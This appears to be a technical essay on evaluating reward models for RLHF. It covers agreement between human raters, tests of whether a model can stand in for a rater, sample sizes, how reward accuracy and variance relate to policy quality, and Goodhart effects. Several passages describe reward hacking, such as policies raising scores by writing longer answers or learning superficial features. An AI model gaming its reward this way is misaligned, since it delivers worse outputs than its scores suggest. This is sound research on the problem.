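The table has raw agreement rates from two OpenAI projects that measured people and reward models on similar comparisons. The last two columns are the values of $q$ and $p$ that the formulas imply. The reward model in the summarisation rows has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained only on summaries of Reddit posts.

| Pairs compared | Two raters | Rater with majority of others | Reward model with one rater | Implied accuracy, rater | Implied accuracy, reward model |
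|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 1.3B supervised policy | 68.6% | 74.4% | 70.8% | 80% | 84% |
| Reddit summaries, 6.7B supervised policy | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 82% | 81% |
| Reddit summaries, 6.7B policy after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 66.0% | 62.3% | 73% | 77% |
| News summaries, 6.7B supervised policy | 66.9% | 74.5% | 66.5% | 79% | 78% |
| InstructGPT, raters the reward model learned from | 72.6% | – | 72.4% | 84% | 83% |
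| InstructGPT, raters left out of its training | 72.6% | – | 69.6% | 84% | 79% |

In five of the six rows, the reward model agrees with a rater about as often as another rater does, but the uncertainty is large. In the first row, the standard errors are 1.7 points for the raters and 1.8 for the reward model, so the reward model's 2.2-point lead could easily be due to chance. For the policy trained with reinforcement learning, the standard error for the raters is 5.9 points.

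The second and third rows show how misleading the reward model's figure can be on its own. Between them its agreement with raters falls from 69.7% to 62.3%, which looks like a reward model failing on the new policy's answers. But agreement between raters falls too, from 70.8% to 60.4%. Two samples from a well-trained policy are often similar in quality, and people find them hard to separate. Relative to people, the reward model did no worse. (Whether this is good enough for further training is a separate question, since a noisier signal is still a noisier signal.)

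For the InstructGPT figures, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models' 69.6% accuracy is best compared with the 72.6% agreement among the original team, because the cross-validation groups seem to be subdivisions of that team. The paper also reports 77.3% agreement among a separate team that produced no training data. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because the paper calls both this team and the cross-validation test groups "held-out". The separate team agreed more than the original team even though it hadn't taken the screening test that the original team passed. High agreement doesn't show that raters are skilled, and the two teams may have judged different pairs.

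Stiennon and colleagues also report that labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, with a standard error of 4 points. Either the researchers' 73% is low by chance, or the pairs that two researchers both judged were harder than the rest. If two groups independently judge the same pairs, agreement between the groups can't exceed agreement within the more consistent group, and labellers agreed with one another only 68.6% of the time on these summaries. The higher figure therefore can't mean that the labellers were better than the researchers.

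The researchers' judgments are still useful as a common reference. On the same kind of summaries, the reward model agreed with them 78% of the time, about as often as a single labeller did, and a majority vote of labellers agreed with them 84% of the time. The standard errors are between three and four points, so the six-point gap is at best weak evidence that the reward model agrees with the researchers less often than the majority vote does. But we would expect such a gap if the reward model were about as accurate as one person.

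### Easy pairs and hard pairs

The noise model wrongly assumes that every pair is equally difficult. In the summarisation data, labellers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons (two varied samples from one trained policy) to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

Differences in difficulty lower the ceiling. For an extreme case, suppose that on 46% of pairs the better answer is obvious to everybody, and on the other 54% people flip a coin. Two raters again agree on 73%. But now a perfect reward model also matches a rater on only 73%, since nothing can predict a coin flip. In general, when raters judge independently, the highest possible agreement with a single rater lies somewhere between

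$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If raters agree 73% of the time, a reward model that always predicted the majority preference would agree with a single rater between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how disagreement is spread across comparisons. A reward model that scores 73% could be anything from perfect to only as good as one rater.

Collecting more labels per pair narrows this down. If labellers disagreed only on pairs where they were choosing at random, a majority of three would agree with a researcher no more often than one labeller does, because the majority of three random choices is also random. If all pairs were equally hard, agreement would rise from 72% to 78%. It actually rose to 77%. If half the pairs are easier and half harder, by whatever amount fits these figures, the ceiling on agreement is about 82%, compared with 83% for pairs of equal difficulty.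 That estimate is rough, because the paper gives no margin of error for the three-label figure, but it suggests that a reward model could agree with researchers substantially more often than one labeller does.

Low agreement isn't a good reason to throw labels away. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers who agreed less with others did not help. Labels that raters were less confident about still improved the reward model, though less than confident ones did. A label that is right 65% of the time is weak evidence, but a reward model can combine the evidence from many such labels.

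An average over easy and hard pairs can also hide a consistent mistake. In another test of the same reward model, people edited summaries to improve them, and then other people and the reward model compared the edited versions with the originals. The reward model preferred the edited version 83.7% of the time, and people preferred it 85.6% of the time. The two rates were almost equal when the edit made the summary longer, but when it made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time and the reward model only 66.0%. Most of the edits evidently made the summary longer, so the gap on shorter edits barely affected the overall figures.

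Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with their image judge. Despite its high kappa, it scored two of their methods 0.38 points apart on a two-point scale, while two people scored them 0.03 apart, and the researchers withdrew the claim that depended on this gap. A developer who plans to optimise against a reward model should therefore measure its agreement with people separately by features such as length, tone and topic, and report the agreement among people beside each result.

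### Mistakes or differences of taste?

So far every disagreement has been a mistake, but differences in preference can produce the same numbers. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 84% of people prefer a brief reply to the professor in the earlier example and 16% prefer a detailed one. Two people chosen at random will agree on 73% of such pairs. If the dataset has one label per pair and doesn't record who gave it, it looks exactly the same in both cases.

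A single reward model can't distinguish the two cases, because the Bradley-Terry model treats all disagreement as noise. If raters split 84–16 in favor of the brief reply, a reward model trained on their choices scores that reply $\ln(0.84/0.16)$, or about 1.66 points, higher. If the reference policy was equally likely to write either reply, the exact solution of the training objective with $\beta = 0.1$ is a policy that is $(0.84/0.16)^{10}$, or about 16 million, times as likely to write the brief reply as the other one.

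If the 16% were mistakes, this is what everyone wants. If they reflected different tastes, about one user in six gets the less suitable reply nearly every time, and raising the reward model's agreement with the raters won't fix that. A reward model with no information about who is asking can't match more than 84% of these people.

There is little evidence, most of it indirect, about how much of people's disagreement is a matter of taste. The best evidence that much of it is error comes from Stiennon and colleagues, whose researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. People seem to overlook things or read the criteria differently, and discussion resolves these differences. But discussion can also persuade people to go along with a colleague, and these researchers were on one team with a shared idea of a good summary.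 Chatbot users would probably not agree as much after discussion.

In the InstructGPT cross-validation, however, reward models were 2.8 points less accurate at predicting raters they had not learned from than raters they had. If raters differed only through random slips, accuracy would have been the same for both groups, so the raters must have had some stable habits or preferences of their own. The drop is small, but it may understate the differences among users, because one company had recruited and instructed all of these raters.

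Some disagreements are hard to put in either category. Stiennon and colleagues describe a difficult pair in which one summary covered the main point of a post but got a detail wrong, while the other was accurate but missed the gist. Four labellers preferred the first and three the second. The labellers' instructions listed accuracy and coverage among the qualities of a good summary, ranked them loosely, and said there were no hard rules for trading them off. In Deng and colleagues' ratings of figures, two raters judging whether a caption matched its figure came within one point of each other only 52.5% of the time, and much of the disagreement was about how fully a caption should describe the figure. Clearer instructions might remove a disagreement like that by deciding the question for the raters, but this wouldn't show that they had already agreed.

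A developer can test more directly whether raters disagree because of random error or taste by asking the same people to judge the same pairs again some weeks later. If the cause is random error, raters will agree with their own earlier choices about as often as with a colleague's, which is 73% of the time in the example. If it is taste, they will repeat nearly all of their choices. The result would normally fall in between, and it would show how much a more accurate reward model could help and how much would require different rewards for different users.

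Agreement among people is low in some more recent preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) lists human agreement on 20 datasets, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha was 0.28 on MultiPref, which contains preferences between language models' answers. That would correspond to 64% raw agreement if people had to choose one of two answers. Alpha was 0.12 for preferences between generated images and 0.04 for those between generated videos, compared with 0.60 for ratings of summaries and 0.72 for sentiment in restaurant reviews. A low alpha could mean that people were careless or that they liked different things, but when alpha is near zero, a single reward model has very little shared opinion to learn.

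### Testing whether a model can stand in for a rater

Comparing two percentages by eye leaves open how close is close enough. Calderon and colleagues turned the comparison into a formal test, which they call the alternative annotator test. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, and it works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, compute the share of the remaining raters who agree with that rater, and the share who agree with the model.
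2. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the rater's, and how often the rater's is at least as high as the model's. Items on which they draw level count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the rater's rate minus a margin, $\varepsilon$. The margin is an allowance for the model being cheaper. The researchers used 0.1 when the raters were crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
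4. Repeat with each rater set aside in turn, and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The researchers tried this procedure on six language models acting as judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one passed on most of the ten datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench when given plain instructions, even though the best matched the experts' majority vote 68% of the time. These models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current judges, but the procedure is still useful. It uses only the model's choices, so a developer can apply it to a reward model by counting the higher-scoring answer as its choice.

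The margins are very generous for that purpose. With three raters and a forced choice between two answers, the test examines exactly the difference between the raw rate at which raters agree with one another and the raw rate at which the model agrees with them. If raters agree 73% of the time, a reward model can pass with a margin of 0.1 by matching them just over 63% of the time. With a margin of 0.2, it can pass by matching them just over 53% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. A wide margin may be sensible when the alternative is paying an expert for each label, but it makes less sense for a reward model that will score hundreds of thousands of answers while a policy is being trained to maximize those scores.

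Omar and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the first test, designed a successor for data in which different people label different items, as is usual with preferences. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three has dropped. Repeating this on many random resamples of the items shows how certain the result is. By default, disagreement among the three labels may grow by at most 10%. If raters agree on 73% of two-way choices, the model must agree with a single rater at least about 69% of the time, a much stricter standard than either margin above.

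One dataset in the paper has a separate set of correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across all the datasets, the 18 judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt. On MultiPref, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the panel's alpha from 0.28 to 0.33, while replacing one with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 0.12.

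Both tests reward agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge for their test always predicts the majority vote. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters with different opinions. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. They suggest running the test separately within each group if the data records each rater's group. Without that information, a stricter version of the test also fails a model that makes the panel more consistent than people are, on the grounds that it hides real variety in opinion.

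Neither test is very useful when people barely agree. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A reward model that shares its raters' mistakes will also do better on both tests.

### How many pairs does it take?

Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 labelled items, and Omar and colleagues find that about 100 are often enough, though two-way choices require more. These samples can be small because the tests either allow wide margins or are designed to detect large differences. Determining whether a reward model is a few points better or worse than a rater takes far more items.

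The most economical design has two people label every pair and compares the reward model with both. Score a pair 1 if the raters agree and the reward model disagrees with them, $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ if the raters disagree with each other (the reward model must then match exactly one of them), and 0 if all three agree. The average of these scores is the raters' agreement rate minus the reward model's. If $g$ is the true gap and the raters agree on 73% of pairs, the variance of the scores is $0.2025 + g - g^2$. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level then gives

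$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(0.2025 + g - g^2)}{g^2}$$

| Reward model behind raters by | Pairs needed, with two labels each |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 230 |
| 5 points | 780 |
| 3 points | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 4,400 |

With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, so a reward model that appears to match people could easily be eight points worse.

Gaps of this size are worth detecting because closing them takes much more data. When Stiennon and colleagues doubled their training data, the reward model's accuracy rose by only about 1.1 points. At that rate, gaining three points would take six to seven times as many comparisons.

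The table also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same ranking are highly correlated, so developers who collect rankings probably have fewer independent pairs than they think. To detect a three-point gap, a developer would do better to take one pair from each of 2,000 prompts than 36 pairs from each of 56 prompts.

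## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Requiring a reward model to agree with people about as often as people agree with one another makes sense only if more accurate reward models produce better policies. Most public rankings of reward models rest on the same assumption. Since 2024, several groups have tested it by optimising policies against many reward models and comparing the results. They found that accuracy is only loosely linked to policy quality, and that the link is looser for online training than for best-of-n sampling.

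### Accuracy as a forecast

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the gold reward, the true quality that the others only approximate. This gave 90 combinations of a gold reward and an imperfect proxy. For each one they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold reward, with identical settings, and computed

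$$\text{share of gain kept} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is a policy's average gold score and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. A value of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold reward, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse. The shortfall is called policy regret.

Accuracy was measured on RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The rank correlation between accuracy and the share of gain kept was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling but only 0.61 for PPO run without a KL penalty. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

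The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and PPO's results also depended on the prompts used to measure accuracy. It weakened steadily as the researchers rewrote a larger share of those prompts. Measuring accuracy and results on the same subject didn't reliably strengthen the correlation. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO's results on mathematics, while accuracy on safety prompts had a correlation of 0.31 with those same results.

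Some simple theory shows what accuracy would mean if reward errors were well behaved. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Some of each extra point of proxy reward is then real improvement and the rest is luck. Wen and colleagues calculated the relationship between accuracy and the real share numerically, but their equations reduce to

$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\!\big(180^\circ \times (\text{accuracy} - 0.5)\big)$$

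At 60% accuracy only about 10% of each extra point is real. At 75% it is half, and at 90% it is 90%.

In this idealised case, accuracy would be all a developer needed to know, and higher proxy reward would always mean higher gold reward on average. The experimental results were different. When one reward model was the gold standard, gold reward hardly fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. With a different gold standard, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case. Accuracy measures how often a reward model is wrong, but not whether its mistakes are random or occur in responses that optimisation tends to select.

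In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues had people judge policies trained with different reward models. They used each of nine public reward models to choose among 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained a version of Llama on each reward model's choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes between the models. Of the measures computed on human preference data, accuracy best predicted the votes. A reward model's accuracy on its worst categories of prompt was a better predictor than its average accuracy, and correlated with the votes at up to 0.80. The researchers suggest that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area.

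This is the best evidence for using accuracy to choose a reward model, but the policies were trained with DPO on a single batch of the starting model's answers, so they never generated new answers that the reward models could score too highly. Even so, four of the nine trained models scored no higher than the starting model, including the one trained with a 340-billion-parameter reward model. The best trained model would beat the starting model in about 55% of votes.

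A reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality less well when users want different things. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of answers that were both good in general but differed in whether they met a particular user's stated needs. No reward model reached 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. They then used six reward models to train a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with PPO, and the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the policy's results was 0.37. This was higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 for the two older personalised benchmarks they tested, but with only six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be unlikely to arise by chance.

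### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy-gradient training also depends on the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, capture the gaps with reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the answers that a given policy is likely to produce:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

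Here $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy for the same prompt. The link with training is easiest to see in RLOO with two samples per prompt, the version these researchers used, where each answer's update is proportional to its score minus the other's. If all the likely answers get nearly the same score, the updates are nearly zero, however well the reward model ranks them.

The paper's first theorem turns this into a bound. Let $t$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by some fixed amount. Then

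$$t \;\geq\; c \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where $c$ depends on the size of the increase, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and the network. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for gold reward as well as proxy reward. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and also keeps its rate of change small, so training can't quickly escape the flat region. It works in one direction only: low variance guarantees slow training, but high variance doesn't guarantee fast training, or training in the right direction.

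A small example shows how a worse ranking can win. A policy is equally likely to write three draft replies to the professor, with true qualities of 1, 0 and −1. Reward model A scores them 0.01, 0 and −0.01, a perfect ranking. Reward model B scores them 1, −1 and −0.9, so it orders the two weaker drafts wrongly. In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Without a KL penalty, training changes the logit at the rate

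$$\pi(y) \times \big(r(y) - \text{average score}\big)$$

Training promotes the best draft at a rate of 0.0033 with reward model A and 0.43 with reward model B, so B promotes it 130 times as fast even though B is less accurate.

Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version for policies of this simple kind. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it, and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it much sooner. The inaccurate one scores one good answer far above the rest and gets nearly all the other comparisons wrong. With 1,000 possible answers, it orders at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. The time it needs grows in inverse proportion to the policy's initial chance of writing the good answer, so it works quickly only if that chance is already reasonable. Nobody would build such a reward model, and the theorem isn't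 an argument for inaccuracy. In the paper's general version, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly.

Doubling all the scores quadruples their variance, but the researchers found in preliminary tests that multiplying the scores by a constant didn't change the results. They point out that it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. GRPO rescales each group of answers separately, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A reward model like A, whose scores are merely compressed, would therefore produce almost the same GRPO updates as one with the scores spread out. The bound is probably a better guide to RLOO and PPO than to GRPO, though when a group's scores are nearly equal and the small differences are themselves errors, GRPO mostly amplifies noise.

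### The spread of scores in practice

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the gold reward and a fine-tuned 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the starting policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, in which the starting policy had written both answers, and off-policy pairs, which other models had written for the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth reward model by dividing the gold reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserved the ranking of answers to each prompt.

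| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken scores | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

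The researchers rescaled each reward model so that its scores across all prompts and answers had a variance of 1. Each variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For the reward model trained without on-policy pairs, that share is only 31%. The other 69% comes from some prompts getting higher scores than others, and RLOO's baseline subtracts that part.

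A developer choosing by off-policy accuracy would have picked this reward model, which scored highest of the five trained ones at 76.2%. On the policy's own answers, it scored lowest, at 58.7%. Under the normal-noise formula above, an increase in accuracy from 58.7% to 66.0% raises the real share of each extra point of reward from 7% to 23%. The researchers report that reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns higher scores without getting better.

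They then trained policies with RLOO and correlated each property of the six reward models with the gain in gold reward after one epoch:

| Property of the reward model | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.834 | 0.409 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.283 | 0.290 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.507 | −0.070 |
| Average of variance and accuracy (on- and off-policy) | 0.940 | 0.892 |

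The artificial reward model, which has perfect accuracy and very low variance, is one of only six and strongly influences the negative correlations. Among the five trained normally, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999 (calculated from the first table), so this experiment can't show which of the two helped. The artificial reward model does show that accuracy isn't enough. In ordinary practice, though, accuracy and variance may often rise together, and training the reward model on the policy's own answers improved both.

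The correlations also describe only the very beginning of training. An "epoch" in this software covered half of the 8,284 training prompts, and the full runs lasted six epochs. A wide spread of scores makes early progress faster, and in the first couple of epochs one of the proxies outperformed the gold reward itself, whose variance was only 0.256. Accuracy mattered more with longer training because it determines how far the policy can improve. Gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given level of gold reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

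High variance can also speed up training in the wrong direction. In another experiment, with four public reward models and several starting policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate, and gold reward did not rise to match. The best reward model depended on the starting policy, and it wasn't always the most accurate.

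### Mistakes of different kinds

Accuracy gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same research group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) sort reward errors by their effect on training. The most familiar harmful error is a high score for a bad answer that the policy is likely to give. If the mistaken score is below the policy's current average, training discourages the answer anyway, so the error usually does little harm unless that answer is the best one available. Errors on very improbable answers also have little effect at first, because an answer's influence on the gradient is proportional to its probability. But the guarantee that their effect stays small weakens exponentially with training time, so it offers little protection in a long training run.

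Some reward model errors even help the policy improve. Suppose a policy produces an excellent answer 5% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and a poor one 45%, and that their true scores are 1, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.3. By the rule for logits above, correct scores raise the mediocre answer's logit at a rate of 0.10 and the excellent one's at only 0.035, because the policy produces the mediocre answer more often. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy can stall near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, that answer's logit falls and the excellent answer's rises at 0.048. Average quality improves more slowly at first, but the policy is less likely to stall near mediocre answers.

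They used this theory to design versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. Across three families of language models, these usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy. The correlation could still be weak, however, so no score on these measures yet reliably shows that a reward model is good enough.

### Reward models borrowed from elsewhere

The dependence on the policy matters most to developers who download a reward model instead of training one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

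The benchmark predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. The correlation between the benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. Razin and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a closer link for best-of-n, because it uses only the ranking of the answers. A perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always optimal, regardless of the gaps between its scores.

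The results with PPO were different. Malik and colleagues trained the same model with 17 reward models and averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tasks. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a comparable DPO model scored 60.3. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all produced policies that scored close to the DPO model. Within that range, benchmark accuracy made little difference to the policy, which fits Ivison and colleagues' PPO results.

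The researchers reported the best checkpoint from several training settings for each reward model, which may explain some of the levelling-off. Choosing the best checkpoint hides any later decline in the policy's performance, and a more accurate reward model might help by delaying that decline. The result is reassuring for a developer who can evaluate many checkpoints and stop at the right one, but it is weaker evidence that accuracy above 49.8 doesn't matter.

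Two kinds of mismatch between the reward model and the policy lowered the results substantially. The larger drop came when the two started from different models, for example when a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct was used to train the Tulu policy, even though both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from the policy. Some of the benchmark's top-scoring reward models therefore produced weak policies, and changing the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts rather than download the finished model.

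*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a similar finding for a reasoning model. A higher reward model score on the original RewardBench did not always lead to a better policy result on Arena-Hard, and the reward model's vulnerability to hacking mattered more. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when it was trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, and the policy scored about 3% higher on a mathematics competition.

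### Correct choices for bad reasons

Many recent reward models are generative, meaning that they write out an assessment of two answers before choosing one. This lets researchers check whether a correct choice came with a good reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compares two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. When each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, reward rose steadily in both runs. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B deteriorated sharply.

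The researchers attribute this to RRM-32B often choosing correctly for superficial reasons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly ranks the sympathetic reply above the clinical one, but the reason it gives is the bulleted list. A policy trained on such judgements may learn to write lists rather than express sympathy. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each written assessment with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written reasons, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

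They then defined a fidelity score, the share of pairs on which the reward model makes the right choice and gives a matching reason. Across the reward models they tested, the fidelity score had a correlation of 0.947 with the average performance of the trained policies on HelpSteer3, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy.

That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. The paper lists the results for the other six policies, so it is possible to recalculate the correlations without it:

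| Benchmark | Accuracy, all reward models | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all reward models | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Adding a seventh policy with an average score of about 54.8 reproduces five of the six published correlations, so the original analysis almost certainly covered these seven reward models. Without RRM-32B, accuracy predicts policy performance fairly well and fidelity predicts it somewhat better. With so few reward models, the remaining difference could be chance.

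The finding still matters because a developer sets a threshold mainly to avoid runs that damage the policy, and accuracy didn't predict the one damaging run. But a single failure can't establish that the fidelity score would predict others. Gemini 3 Pro judged the reward models' reasons against reference explanations it had also written, so the score may partly measure how closely those reasons resemble Gemini's.

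*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) independently reached a similar conclusion using explanations written by people. The researchers broke each explanation into separate points and counted how many appeared in a model's own list. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini matched nearly 50% fewer of the human points. In one example, the user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both models preferred the right answer, but o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini gave credit for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human points. When the researchers rewarded a reward model for matching human reasons as well as for correct choices, the policy trained with it improved by 7% on creative writing.

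Both studies treat the written reasons as evidence of what drives the choice, but a model can choose for one reason and write a plausible justification based on another. Neither method applies to a reward model that outputs only a number. A developer can test such a model for superficial preferences by changing one feature at a time, such as adding bullet points to the worse answer, and seeing whether the ranking changes.

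### What to measure before going online

A developer should measure reward variance on the prompts and policy that the online run will use. This takes little work because it needs no human labels. Razin and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 500 training prompts, and the same 5,000 scores can be used to calculate how much of the spread is between answers to the same prompt. No study has established a minimum value. The five ordinary reward models in their main experiment had variances from 0.31 to 0.63, but the measure is most useful for comparing candidate reward models on the same policy. A candidate with a much lower variance than the others will probably need a longer run.

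Measuring on-policy accuracy requires people to compare pairs of the policy's answers, with two raters per pair so that their agreement can be measured. The result will usually be lower than a benchmark score because answers from one policy tend to be close in quality. In the experiment above, the best on-policy accuracy of any trained reward model was 66%, even though the gold labels contained no human disagreement. A 75% pass mark taken from an off-policy benchmark would have rejected all five reward models if applied to their on-policy accuracy. Applied to their off-policy accuracy, it would have approved the three models with the lowest on-policy accuracy.

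Wen and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers didn't consistently predict the outcome better than its accuracy on RewardBench's ready-made pairs. For PPO, the rank correlation with the outcome was 0.65 using the policy's answers and 0.61 using RewardBench, a difference within the margin of error. For best-of-n, using the policy's answers gave a lower correlation than using RewardBench. But their reward models all learned from the same answers and differed only in how many training labels were wrong, so one was unlikely to be good on other models' answers and bad on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues tested reward models that did differ in this way, and the two accuracies ranked them in nearly opposite orders. A developer comparing reward models from different sources is in a situation closer to Razin and colleagues' experiment.

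For PPO, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions from pairs that compared one of the best answers with a middling one, presumably because training soon moves the policy towards better answers. Random pairs contain few such answers, so it makes sense to add some pairs drawn from the answers that the reward model scores highest, and to report accuracy on them separately. Frick and colleagues' result is another reason to report accuracy by type of prompt.

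The remedy depends on which of the two measurements is poor. If the reward model is accurate enough on the policy's answers but its scores barely differ, the developer can train it on more on-policy pairs or use an algorithm that rescales the scores for each prompt. If the scores are widely spread but often wrong, rescaling them or training the policy for longer will only make the policy learn the mistakes more thoroughly.

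## How does optimisation turn reward errors into worse outputs?

Even if a reward model's errors average out to zero across all answers, it will overrate the answers that a policy learns to give, because optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates as well as answers that are good. This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Some forms of the effect only waste part of the optimisation, while others make the policy worse.

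### Overrated winners

Suppose a policy generates 100 answers to a prompt. Their true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The errors average zero over all possible answers, but the highest-scoring of the 100 has an expected score of about 3.5, half of which is error. With 1,000 answers, the expected top score rises to about 4.6, and half of that is also error.

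Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. If quality $g$ and error $z$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with score $s = g + z$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[g] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g) + \mathrm{Var}(z)}\,\big(s - \mathbb{E}[g] - \mathbb{E}[z]\big)$$

The fraction is the share of each extra point of reward that is real, calculated from accuracy in the previous section. In the example it is one half, which corresponds to 75% accuracy. The formula also holds approximately when the error isn't normally distributed but stays within a narrow range.

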